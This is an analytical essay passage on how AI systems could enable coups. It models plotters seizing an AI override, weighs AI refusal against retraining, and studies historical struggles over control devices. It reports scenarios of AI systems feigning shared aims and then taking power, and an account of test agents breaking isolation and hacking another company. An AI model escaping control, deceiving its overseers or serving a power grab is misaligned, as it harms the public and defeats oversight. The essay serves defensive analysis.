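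A leader has to earn and keep a soldier's loyalty, but an AI that could do the soldier's job might obey one person from the day it is installed. Forethought calls this singular loyalty and distinguishes it from secret loyalty, which the AI's builders or overseers do not know about. A leader with enough singularly loyal AI workers would not need to win anyone over. Strikes would lose their force because the AI workers would do the strikers' jobs, and the leader could later replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

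Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law rather than be slavishly loyal, especially in the armed forces, but explains why that pressure might fail. A head of state is often the formal commander of the military, which gives him a respectable reason to ask that its machines obey him. Rules for hard cases are difficult to write, since legality is often a matter of degree and two authorities may disagree about what the law says. In a war or a pandemic, a government may install systems quickly and with little checking. In one scenario, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, and in some circumstances they obey him even when his orders are illegal. Davidson said in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that current American law might well allow someone to program military robots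 simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

A partly automated army could be enough to make the override the decisive target, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

The argument has limits, and Forethought states the main one. The argument concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategic planning, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought says these are far beyond the AI of 2025. Somebody also has to install AI workers before they can replace the civil service, and officials can object while they still hold their posts. How they object matters. In another of the scenarios, a popular president puts loyal AI systems throughout the executive branch, and officials resign in protest, leaving vacancies that he fills with more AI systems. If they had stayed and refused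 to cooperate, he would at least have had a dispute to settle.

### The army game with captured units

In the game with 100 equal army units, a coup needs 40 of them. If an AI operates *a* of the units, and these obey whoever holds the override, plotters who capture it need only 40 − *a* of the human-run units. The payoffs stay the same, so a commander still joins only if he thinks the chance of success is above 80%.

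This version assumes that the captured units obey completely throughout the coup, and that each counts as much as a human-run unit. Commanders know how many units the plotters have captured. Each commander guesses the probability that any other will join, and treats the others' decisions as independent. Units that do not join stay in barracks.

| Captured units (*a*) | Human-run units still needed | As a share of human-run units | A commander joins if he thinks each colleague's chance of joining is above |
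|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 of 100 | 40% | about 43% |
| 15 | 25 of 85 | 29% | about 32% |
| 40 | 0 of 60 | 0% | any level |

With *a* = 0, this is the original game, and the override adds nothing to the plotters' strength. With *a* = 15, the plotters still need human support, but commanders will join with much less confidence in one another. For example, a commander who thinks each colleague has a 35% chance of joining estimates the coup's chance of success at about 21% without captured units, and stays out. With 15 captured units, he estimates it at about 91% and joins, though his opinion of his colleagues is the same. With *a* = 40, the coup wins even if all 60 commanders stay out. Each of them therefore gains by joining, and an observer could not infer from a unanimous army what its officers wanted.

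Plotters might not need to capture as many as 40 units. In the global game that Baker and colleagues use, a coup with these payoffs succeeds without any public signal if it needs at most one fifth of the participants to join. If the plotters capture 15 units, they need 29% of the rest, so the coup fails unless they can also make a convincing announcement. If they capture 25, they need 15 of the remaining 75, which is exactly one fifth, and the rest of the army follows without an announcement. If the loss from joining a failed coup were 9 instead of 4, the plotters would have to capture 34.

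Captured units do less than volunteers to convince other officers that a coup will succeed. If 15 human commanders join, their colleagues learn that 15 people who know the army well expect the coup to win, but if 15 drone squadrons join because someone has taken over the override, officers learn only that someone has taken it over. The plotters therefore gain more if other officers do not know why the drones moved, and a government gains by telling them quickly.

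The result depends heavily on the assumption of complete obedience. Suppose the plotters have captured 40 units, but commanders think there is a one-in-four chance that the lawful holders will cancel the orders by morning. A commander who expects his colleagues to stay out now puts the chance of success at 75%, below the 80% he requires, so he stays out too. If he expects them all to join, the coup can win without the AI units, so he joins. The possibility that one lawful holder is still at large is therefore enough to restore the original game's two stable outcomes, in which either all the commanders join or all stay out.

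Davidson said on AXRP that if 10% of the forces were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. The requirement of 40 units assumes that the other 60 could act against the coup. If some of them cannot, a simple adjustment is to require 40% of the units that can. With 90 units idle, the plotters need 4 of the remaining 10, and in Davidson's example they have all 10. This matters for designers who want military AI to stand still whenever it is unsure whom to obey, because if half the army did so, the number of units a coup needs would fall from 40 to 20.

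### Four ways to use an AI in government

In the simplest arrangement, the AI only advises ministers and officers, and people carry out every decision. Capturing it gives the plotters no units, so by the test it is not a decisive target, though it could still change the outcome. Forethought describes an army in which most personnel rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack into it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Advice to one officer at a time looks like a private message, which Singh considers much weaker than a broadcast. But if every officer knows that his colleagues consult the same system, he can guess what they have just read. The adviser then works much like the state television station and has the same weakness, since an officer can check its advice by ringing a colleague or turning on another channel. Chin and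 colleagues note that a political party or a schoolteacher can be in control without physically controlling anything, and they argue that people can lose some control to AI systems far below superintelligence. An adviser that everybody trusts is a plausible example, although people might stop trusting it after discovering one lie.

An AI that administers the state but commands no weapons offers plotters more. It is still not enough for a sudden coup, because any loyal battalion could occupy the ministry, but it can reduce the number of battalions able to do so. If the AI schedules military fuel and the plotters use it to ground 30 of 100 units, choosing ones that they do not trust, the coup needs 40% of the remaining 70, which is 28 units. The administrative AI may be more useful than the drones for a self-coup. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, and Forethought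 points out that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully, for example by enforcing tax law mainly against opponents. Davidson's example of a slow self-coup is Venezuela, which went from a healthy democracy to an authoritarian state after long manoeuvring, during which its leader spent some time in prison. A slow takeover gives opponents time to react, but that time helps them less if each step looks lawful when it happens.

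Capturing only the administrative AI would not win a coup, but it could help a junta stay in power afterwards. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with how it ran the country. Soldiers could hold the buildings but could not make everyone cooperate. Sufficiently powerful AI, he said, might let a junta replace the people who refused.

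The game most directly describes an AI that operates part of the armed forces, where capturing 15 units out of 100 gives a coup a strong start and capturing 40 wins it. But drones do not collect taxes or unload ships, so a junta that had only drones might end up like Wolfgang Kapp in 1920, who held the government quarter while the staff stayed at home. Governments and suppliers already disagree about whether military AI would obey unlawful orders. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic refused to sign off on a contract unless the US Department of Defense promised not to use its technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The department accused the company of trying to dictate how the country fights its wars, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained of being "dependent on this one provider". The department labelled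 Anthropic a supply-chain threat, and Anthropic sued. Reason reported in May 2026 that the two sides were still in court and in closed negotiations.

Both sides had a point that bears on coups. A supplier that can restrict what an army's AI will do is an outside check on a president who wants to use it against the public. It is also a private company with some control over the state's weapons, so a designer should treat it as an unofficial holder of the override. If the army removes the supplier's limits without replacing them, the AI will obey whoever gives the orders.

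The republic's steward combines all of these roles, though human officers command the infantry. Suppose the drones amount to 15 of the 100 units. Plotters who captured the steward would need 25 of the other 85. If they also used it to ground 40 of the human-run units, they would need 24 of the 60 still able to act. They already have 15, so they would need 9 of the remaining 45. That is one fifth, a share at which the global game predicts that the rest will join unprompted. On these numbers the steward could be a decisive target even though it commands no infantry. If the infantry keeps its own fuel and can receive orders without going through the steward, the plotters can't ground those units, so they again need 25 of the other 85 and have to persuade people. This precaution takes less work than redesigning the override, and it works whoever the holders are.

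### Whether control of the AI means control of the country

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said in an interview that "whoever controls this army of superintelligences would be able to control the country". Epoch TV aired the interview on 24 September 2026, and Burg and Jekielek reported it for *The Epoch Times*. He added that nationalising the AI companies would not solve the problem, because it would move that power to the presidency. In 80,000 Hours' podcast *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he said that a government racing against a rival would let superintelligent systems design weapons, run the factories and eventually conduct wars in place of the generals. Once such systems command an army of robots, he argued, the police and the uniformed forces no longer hold the real power.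 He also said that today's AIs are "very far" from being able to do this, though he thinks they could get there within a couple of years if the current trend continues.

Much of this claim is true by definition. If a person controls an army that can defeat everyone else, that person can control the country. The disagreement is over the word "controls", which implies that the army obeys, that the controls work and that nobody else can use them. Holding an override doesn't guarantee that kind of control, and most of the replies to Kokotajlo argue against assuming that it does.

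One reply is that people outside the system can still refuse to cooperate. They can strike, desert, block roads or decline to pay taxes, as Berliners did in 1920. Forethought answers that AI workers would take their places. It also compares AI revenue to the "resource curse" in countries that live on oil. A government that earns its money from AI companies, rather than from taxing citizens' work, has less reason to care whether citizens prosper or cooperate. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". Both answers are convincing only for a state that has automated nearly everything. The republic still depends on infantry, crane operators at its ports and the staff of its power stations. Their refusal would matter a great deal if it came within days and they knew that enough of their colleagues were refusing too. A designer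 can therefore treat the number of essential jobs that people still do as a safeguard, and should notice when a plan to save money reduces it.

Foreign states might also react. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke its rivals into sabotage, including attacks on data centres, according to a summary in Common Dreams' opinion article *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Kokotajlo fears the same thing, and imagines a Russian leader worrying that American AI may find a way to neutralise his nuclear weapons any month now. But this argument concerns a race between great powers, and it applies only partly to coups. Rivals might attack plotters in Washington or Beijing who were about to gain a superintelligence of their own. They would have little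 reason to sabotage a tax-collecting steward in a republic of ten million people. There, a neighbour's air force is more likely to intervene in answer to a call for help, as Nigeria's did in Benin.

Kokotajlo's team has proposed a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, under which each side could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal, either with kill switches or because the centres stood in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The plan is meant to stop either side from breaking the agreement, but it would also prevent anyone who seized power in one capital from locking out everyone able to shut down the machines. The same arrangement would let a foreign rival threaten a lawful government, so a state would give up some of its independence in exchange for protection against coups.

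### An AI that refuses to help

Of these conditions, obedience is the one that designers can most readily shape. A steward that refused to take part in an unlawful seizure of power would be of little use to plotters. Anthropic has tried to write this refusal into *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses at various stages of training. The writer Doug Belshaw compares Claude's role under it to that of a conscientious objector. By his account, Claude is meant to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

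The document pairs this refusal with a priority on human oversight, under which the model should not actively undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop. This does not require blind obedience, even to Anthropic. A steward built on these lines would refuse to surround parliament and would let people switch it off. That combination is sensible for preventing coups, because plotters who captured the override could halt the steward but could not use it to carry out the coup.

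Retraining is the weak point in a steward's refusal to help a coup. If the plotters look like appropriately sanctioned humans, a steward that accepts correction may also let them train the refusal out of it. The refusal then only delays them, and how well it protects the state depends on how long retraining takes. Parliament and the courts have six weeks to act if engineers need that long to retrain, test and reinstall the steward, but only an evening if the plotters can restore an older version without the refusal that quickly. The writer known as thezvi observes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution does not specify who is in charge of changing it or who has to approve a change. He thinks it is much too early to make it hard to amend, which is reasonable for a young company document. A state could not leave these questions open for its steward's rules, since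 whoever could rewrite them would hold part of the override.

The document may not apply to the systems that matter most for a coup. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. It also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. A system that flies drones would presumably be specialised. Judging by the dispute with the Pentagon, its buyer might not want it to refuse orders.

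An AI may also find it hard to judge which orders to refuse. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups, but doubts that anyone can yet do this reliably. An AI may lack the context to tell whether an order is legal, and a leader with good AI advisers could prepare justifications that persuade it. Suppose the republic's election ends in a dispute, and the president and his challenger both claim to be its lawful head. The steward has to choose one of them or stand aside. If it chooses, it has decided who governs. If it stands aside, its units stay out of the contest, so either claimant needs fewer units for a coup. A rule about refusing unlawful orders doesn't settle this, because the claimants disagree about the law itself. It would be better to name a court or another body whose ruling the steward must accept, though plotters would then have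 a reason to capture that body.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI systems must stay under direct human control and should owe people fiduciary duties, as professional advisers do, including loyalty to human interests and openness about what they are doing. A company's lawyer takes instructions from its directors but owes loyalty to the company, and should not help a director loot it. Similarly, a steward could take instructions from the override's holders but owe its loyalty to the citizens, so that it could obey the holders on most days and refuse them during a coup. "Human interests" would first need a clearer definition, because plotters also claim to act for the people.

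### An override that nobody can use

The last reply to Kokotajlo, which he partly accepts, is that nobody may be able to control the AIs. Asked whether anyone can, he told 80,000 Hours that at present the answer is "not really", and he expects control to get worse if companies keep racing. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, takes up this theme in his essay *Control Inversion*. In a passage that the newsletter Import AI quotes, he argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will less and less "bestow power" on its users and more and more "absorb" it. On his view, a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating because the winner ends up in conflict with something faster and more strategic than any human. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang, by now Meta's chief AI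 officer, has also warned that people may lose control of such systems and has rejected a "handover" of society to them.

If Aguirre is right, the override of a superintelligent steward would be useless both to plotters who captured it and to the lawful government defending it. The events of 2026 offer some support for a milder version of his view. Burg and Jekielek report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated during a test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that at least 700 of them joined in breaking out and hacking into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had relaxed some of its usual safety measures for the test, so the episode does not show how the agents would have behaved under full protection. Afterwards, OpenAI could still pause the training of its models, but it had more trouble making them pursue the goals it intended. If that pattern held for a governing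 AI, stop power would outlast redirect power, and plotters could shut the state down but not steer it.

How far the argument applies depends on what kind of AI the state uses. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) is most concerned about systems that combine intelligence, generality and autonomy at or above the level of the best humans. He writes that existing systems may be highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous within a limited scope. A steward that routes tankers and assesses taxes could belong to the last group. Its override would probably work, but it would be less valuable to plotters than the override of Kokotajlo's army of superintelligences, because they would still have to deal with human soldiers. As the AI becomes more capable, its override becomes more valuable to plotters but, in Aguirre's view, less likely to work.

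The danger of a coup remains at the upper end of that range, because plotters may wrongly believe they control the AI. Forethought considers people who stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims, and says the coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power for themselves. Under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, such a coup could count as a success in their dataset.

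## Cases in which a control device was at stake in a struggle for power

No coup has yet targeted the override of a governing AI, so a designer can check the five conditions only against struggles over other control devices. Nuclear launch systems, the voting rules of a fund that runs on software, and a company board's power to dismiss its chief executive all resemble an override in that they let a few people command something much larger than themselves.

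### The device at Reggan, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers, hoping to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. At Reggan, a desert base about 1,000 miles south of the coast, French engineers were preparing the country's fourth nuclear test under General Jean Thiry. The government in Paris told Thiry to go ahead with the test. But Challe, a fellow air force general who knew him well, telephoned and asked him not to explode the bomb but to "keep it for us".

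The popular version, in which the French hurried the explosion to keep the bomb from the rebels, goes back to a two-page article that Donald Brennan published in 1968. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) points out that Brennan relied largely on one participant, whom he called "Dr. X", and that later writers embellished the story each time they repeated it. The terrorism specialist Brian Jenkins went to the other extreme and concluded, after speaking to former French officials, that none of this had happened.

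Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst, gives the fullest reconstruction in a volume of case studies on how political crises have affected the control of nuclear weapons (Sokolski and Tertrais 2013, *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*). He found that the French had scheduled the test for 24 April or later, then put it off to 1 May because the device was not ready. On 22 or 23 April, depending on the source, Paris ordered the test for the 24th or as soon as possible afterwards. So the coup brought the test forward by about a week.

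Tertrais thinks that de Gaulle's main motive for the test was to show who was in charge. Three men who had worked with de Gaulle told a journalist the same in the 1990s. Tertrais argues that a president who feared losing the device would have had it destroyed at once, and would not have asked for a full test with a military exercise around it. The fear of capture was stronger at Reggan. The technical director worried that the rebels in Algiers would use the device as a bargaining chip, and some of the armoured troops at the base openly sympathised with the rebellion. In one account, the director sent out an empty convoy under heavy guard while an engineer drove the core of the bomb to the test tower in his small Citroën. In another, they used the car because of its soft suspension.

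Thiry wavered for about a day. One engineer suspected him of using a bad weather forecast as an excuse to wait and see which side would win. Thiry exploded the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April, although sand was blowing across the site. It yielded about one kiloton instead of the expected 6 to 18.

Brennan and Jenkins were therefore each partly wrong. Fear of capture seems to have influenced the people at the base more than the president. But the evidence for motives is weak, because most of it is recollections from decades later. Pierre Messmer, the defence minister in 1961, once said that de Gaulle wanted to teach the rebels a lesson, and another time that he had confirmed the date himself without asking de Gaulle. Tertrais found no details of the episode in the presidential archives open to him.

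What the rebels could have done with the device matters more for the five-condition test. It was not yet a weapon, because machinery in the test tower, some 50 kilometres from the stores, carried out the last stage of assembly. Exploding the bomb elsewhere would have required designing a new mechanism. The rebels could have set off an explosion in the desert on a day of their choosing, or told the world that they had the bomb. Taking the base by force might have required a regiment of 1,000 to 1,500 men, and the rebels needed their six regiments to hold the coastal cities. Tertrais found no sign that they planned to try. A Jadaliyya article (2022) on how the French have retold the story repeats his warning against exaggerating the danger.

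The generals could count on about 25,000 of the roughly 480,000 French troops in Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the country on television on 23 April, few other units joined the rebellion, and the generals gave up at about 2 a.m. on the 25th. The bomb had not helped them, and its test four hours later did not cause their defeat.

The episode is more informative about obedience. Reggan answered to Paris for the tests but to a regional command for its local defence. On 23 April the regional commander sided with the rebels, and his headquarters ordered every unit in the Sahara, including the base, to obey Challe. Thiry therefore had two seemingly genuine superiors and no rule for deciding which took precedence. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, who assessed the case studies in the same volume, stress that the fate of the device depended on Thiry, who seriously considered the rebels' request. A steward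 could also receive conflicting orders from two apparently lawful authorities, but its designers can settle the order of precedence beforehand.

### The briefcase at Foros, August 1991

The Soviet plotters of 1991 included the chairman of the KGB, the minister of defence and the commander of the ground forces. *The August Coup*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, explains that they acted when they did to prevent the signing, due on 20 August, of a new treaty that would have moved power from Moscow to the republics. On 18 August officials travelled to President Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday house at Foros, on the Crimean coast, to win him over.

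The plotters cut off Gorbachev's communications minutes before they arrived at his house. Three duty officers in a flat 100 metres away looked after the Cheget, a briefcase containing a portable console through which the president could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* reports that at 4:32 p.m. the officers' television went dead, along with every link to Gorbachev and Moscow.

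Nikolai Sokov's chapter on Russia in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* explains how cutting off the president's communications could transfer his power to authorise a nuclear launch. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a console. The minister and the chief of staff could normally use theirs only to confer with the president, but they could authorise a launch if the forces had already moved to a heightened alert and the president's console had been out of contact for an extended period. This rule makes sense in a war in which the first missiles might kill the president. In August 1991, it meant that the people who isolated Gorbachev passed his launch powers to his subordinates, one of whom was a plotter.

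The nuclear briefcase was of little use to the coup plotters. The defence minister had it flown to Moscow on the evening of 19 August 1991, and someone reportedly erased its contents, after which it no longer worked. Gorbachev regained control on 21 August, about 73 hours after he lost it.

On the morning of 19 August, when they announced that they had taken power, the plotters used the system to put the nuclear forces on a higher alert for several hours. A submarine commander later said that all the strategic submarines of the Northern Fleet had received the order. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk told Sokov that staff loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft for the first time he could remember. He said the crews received arming codes and target information and had to be ready to take off within an hour. His account suggests that the order bypassed the commander of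 the air force, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, who openly opposed the coup but could not stop the order.

Specialists disagree about whether the plotters could have launched nuclear weapons. According to Sokov, they could have ordered retaliation if the warning system had registered an attack, but it is unclear whether they could have struck first. Pauly and Sagan cite the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote that the Soviet leader could order a first strike if the general staff turned his permission into a command. If Hoffman is right, they think the plotters could plausibly have launched on their own. Tertrais, however, repeats a report that the chiefs of the three strategic services agreed to cut the plotters off from the command system. The accounts may describe different points in the three days, since the alert came at the very beginning.

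The number of people who took part is uncertain. Sokov says that the seizure needed the collusion of three men, including the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. But the Los Angeles Times (1991), which had reported that Moiseyev supported the coup, corrected itself the next day, saying that nobody had established this. Foreign governments remained worried. The National Security Archive (2021) has published the record of a 2 September meeting at which the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev who had controlled the weapons during the coup, and Nunn was not reassured.

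Tertrais writes that control of nuclear weapons was "a central point" of the 1991 Soviet coup, while Sokov calls it "decidedly marginal" for the Soviet leaders and population. Sokov is more persuasive about the outcome, because the coup collapsed while the plotters still had the nuclear consoles.

The most useful lesson for an override is that passing power to deputies when contact is lost rewards any deputy who can cut the holder off. Designers do this so that the system still works if its main holder dies or disappears. Soviet leaders later took the president's bodyguards away from the KGB, and Boris Yeltsin created a separate agency for government communications, so that no single official controlled both. According to Sokov, they are not known to have changed the rule of succession. The republic could avoid the problem by having the steward do only a restricted set of routine tasks when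 it loses contact with the override's holders. It could also require someone outside the chain of succession to confirm that a holder is missing.

### Why the bomb did not make anyone a government

For about three days, the plotters in Moscow had at least partial command of one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world, but they called off the attack on the parliament because they did not trust their troops. Of the five conditions, the one that the nuclear cases most clearly fail is how much the captured system runs. A government has to collect taxes, run trains and police streets, and a launch console can do none of these.

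A junta cannot easily use a nuclear weapon to frighten people into obeying it. Few people would believe a threat against its own capital, because the explosion would endanger the ministries it wanted to run, its supporters and probably the junta itself. In January 1960, when opponents of de Gaulle's policy rose in Algiers, one of his ministers suggested, apparently half in jest, using the first French atomic bomb on them, but France tested it in the desert as planned.

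When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had nuclear missiles on its territory but not operational control of them. Its military staff studied whether it could use them to deter Russia. The strategic missiles could not hit anything closer than the Urals, so Ukraine could not target Moscow with them, and aiming them at Russia at all would have required taking over the whole command system. Russian missile experts thought Ukraine could gain operational control in about nine months. Ukraine's experts advised against trying, mainly because the state could not afford everything else a nuclear force needs.

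Control of the arsenal may have given the Moscow plotters a way to deter foreign interference. Sokov suggests that the alert was a warning to the United States and NATO to stay out. Foreign interference can decide a coup, as the Nigerian jets may have done in Benin, but nobody abroad was about to send troops to rescue Gorbachev, so the warning probably made no difference.

People have sometimes believed that control of nuclear weapons confers power at home. When Russian President Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, the head of his security service took his nuclear briefcase and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power." Yeltsin remained president for four more years. In Pakistan, President Ghulam Ishaq Khan kept the nuclear programme's secret files from the prime minister after 1988, but he still had to retire in 1993, when he handed the files to the army.

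Pakistan is also the best evidence for the opposite view. Peter Feaver, who compared the case studies, observes that whoever controlled Pakistan's nuclear programme at a given time was really governing the country, and Tertrais thinks that the weapons strengthened the army's position over civilian politicians. That pattern could arise because nuclear control brings political power, or because whoever is already powerful takes charge of the bomb. The president's fate in 1993 fits the second explanation better. Over decades both may be true, since an army can use its custody of the weapons to claim money and deference.

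The comparison with nuclear weapons probably understates what someone could do with stop power over a governing AI. A person who can halt the republic's port scheduling can credibly threaten to close the ports for one afternoon and then reopen them. No use of nuclear weapons is as small or as reversible. Redirect power differs even more from the nuclear cases, because someone who holds it can make the steward do the work of governing.

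### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk was a financial project on the Ethereum blockchain that issued its own digital currency, the Bean. Software held the project's assets, and investors voted on what the software should do. Votes were proportional to the amount of currency each person owned (Schneier, 2022, *Clever Cryptocurrency Theft*). On Sunday 17 April 2022, someone used a temporary majority to approve a transfer of about $182 million, and the software paid it out.

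Beanstalk had an emergency procedure that was faster than its ordinary one. According to the security company Halborn, it required two-thirds of the votes and a 24-hour wait. The attacker met both requirements with a proposal that appeared to be a donation to Ukraine and was public throughout the wait. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* quotes the developers as saying that they "thought it was very strange" but did not know that an attack was in progress.

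Unlike the nuclear cases, this one meets all five conditions, at least on the scale of a single fund. The software controlled the whole treasury. It could not check whether a valid vote served the people whose money it held. The emergency power worked as designed. The payment was complete before anyone understood it, and no lawful vote could bring the money back. The transfer did not need a clerk's signature, so no one could refuse it after the vote.

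The two-thirds rule would have been strict if the voters had been fixed, but anyone could become a voter by acquiring the currency, without the agreement of existing voters. The threshold therefore gave only as much protection as the cost of buying or borrowing enough votes to meet it. A group of nine override holders would have the same weakness if outsiders could rent five of their seats for a day.

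Beanstalk's 24-hour delay failed for a different reason. A waiting period helps only if somebody examines the pending change and has the power to stop it. The republic's 72-hour delay for new holders depends on parliament noticing and understanding the change. If the chief of staff's amendment appeared in the register as a routine correction, the three days might pass without challenge, as Beanstalk's 24 hours did.

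Halborn estimates that the attacker kept about $76 million of the $181 million it counts as stolen. People outside the system could not reverse what the software had done, but they could stop treating its currency, Beans, as valuable. Beans lost 90% of their value almost immediately, and the developers told people not to trade them because the attacker still had more than a third. The developers were reduced to asking for the money back. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that they offered a reward if the thief returned 90% of it.

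Someone robbing a fund needs to control its machinery only once, but after a coup a junta needs to control the machinery of the state every day. It also needs foreign banks, suppliers and the public to keep dealing with the state. If the attacker had wanted to run Beanstalk rather than empty it, the collapse of the currency would have been a defeat.

### OpenAI, November 2023

On 16 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, voting to remove Sam Altman. The next day it announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The company's managers learned of the decision from the public announcement. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, published by DeepLearning.AI, notes that the board had informed Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, only shortly after telling Altman.

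The dismissal lasted less than a week. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned on the Friday Altman was dismissed, as did three senior researchers and dozens of other employees. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, tried to rehire Altman, and by Sunday the board had replaced her. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced in a statement quoted by The Ticker that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

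On Monday a letter began to circulate in which employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The Associated Press, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), reported that a majority of the 770 employees had signed but could not confirm that all the signatures were real. The Ticker reported more than 700 signatures, which would be over 90% of employees, and Fortune (2023) reported that nearly all had signed. One signatory, the researcher Noam Brown, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, also signed and said he regretted his role. On 21 November the company announced an agreement to bring Altman back under a different board.

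The board was the company's lawful overseer and acted within its powers, so this was not a coup in the ordinary sense. It is useful here because the board had something like an override on the company but could not make its decision last. By the five conditions, the device reached only one post. The directors could decide who was called chief executive, but the company's value lay in people who could leave and who would not have obeyed the directors' orders.

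The game with a hundred units helps to explain how quickly employees signed the letter. An employee who threatens to resign alone risks losing their job, so each wants to know what the others will do. The letter was a public signal, because everyone could see the number of signatures rising. Nadella's statement also reduced the penalty for signing and losing, since employees who did so could expect work at Microsoft. As in the game, a smaller penalty means that people need less confidence in winning before they join. For an employee who expected to lose nothing, any chance of success was enough reason to sign.

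The board also made refusal more likely by saying little. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later DeepLearning.AI account, directors had been collecting evidence against Altman but were reluctant to explain the dismissal. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. Staff might have reacted differently to a detailed case. It is unclear how far the signatures expressed loyalty to Altman, concern for the company's survival or reluctance to be the only colleague who had not signed.

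This case implies that the refusals that defeat an illegal seizure of power can also defeat legitimate oversight, because people who refuse are judging the decision and the likely winner, and may not care who has the legal right. If the republic's nine holders lawfully voted to halt the steward, the engineers and the supplier might decline to carry out the vote, especially if a president they admired told them not to. A state that relies on refusal to protect it against a coup therefore has to accept some risk that its own override will fail.

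Staff refusal can also stop being a protection. If AI systems under the board's control had been able to do most of the work, the letter would have been much less threatening. This would be a company-scale version of the change that Forethought worries about.

### What the comparison can support

| Case | What the device commanded | Who could still refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers, 1961 | One explosion at one site | Thiry, and most of the army | The rebels never took it, and the coup collapsed |
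| Moscow, 1991 | The nuclear alert, and possibly a launch | Soldiers, leaders of the republics, crowds | The plotters took it, and the coup collapsed in three days |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | The whole treasury | Nobody, once the vote had passed | The treasury was lost |
| OpenAI, 2023 | The post of chief executive | Nearly all the staff, and a partner | The board reversed its decision within days |

Capture was decisive only at Beanstalk, where execution was automatic and nobody could refuse. In the other cases, a person or a crowd could intervene before the order took effect. This agrees with the five conditions and suggests that a designer should worry most about the parts of a steward's work in which orders take effect without a person having to act.

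The Moscow case is stronger evidence for this than a comparison of four such different organisations. In the same three days, the same plotters gave orders to the nuclear forces and planned an attack on the parliament. Crews loaded weapons onto aircraft when told to, but the plotters could not count on troops to attack civilians. People had to carry out both orders, so automation cannot explain the difference. The crews' order came from higher authorities and told them only to load weapons and stand ready, so they may have seen little reason to ask who was entitled to send it. Soldiers outside the parliament could see what they would be doing and to whom. A captured steward that sent out thousands of small, ordinary-looking instructions might therefore meet little resistance even where people still carried them out.

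Four cases are very few, and they differ in many ways besides automation. Beanstalk's attacker was the only one who seems to have wanted money rather than office, and Beanstalk, unlike France or the Soviet Union, had no police, courts or army of its own. Either difference might help to explain why the capture succeeded. People also know about the Beanstalk theft because it worked, so it is not evidence of how often similar attempts fail. The nuclear coups failed for reasons that would probably have defeated them even if no device had been at stake. In Algiers, the rebels had too few troops and did not seriously try to take the bomb, so the case cannot show what would have happened if they had taken it.

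Near misses are hard to interpret. Pauly and Sagan quote organisational researchers who point out that each time a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence of both the danger and the safety of the system. They propose asking how close the disaster came, whether design or good fortune prevented it, and whether the organisation then changed. Good fortune played a large part in Algiers, since the outcome depended on one hesitant general. The device's peculiar construction also made it hard to misuse, but Pauly and Sagan say nobody has established whether the French intended that as a safeguard. Secrecy makes the answers less reliable, because officials who nearly lost control of a weapon have good reason to describe the episode as safer than it was.

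No case combines software that carries out orders without human help with a system on which millions of people depend every day, the two features that matter most for the republic. Beanstalk had the first and the Soviet state had something like the second. Plotters who captured the steward might keep the public's cooperation for much longer than the Beanstalk thief kept the market's, because traders could sell the Bean in minutes but the public would still need the steward's fuel and hospital deliveries.

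## How many people should hold the override

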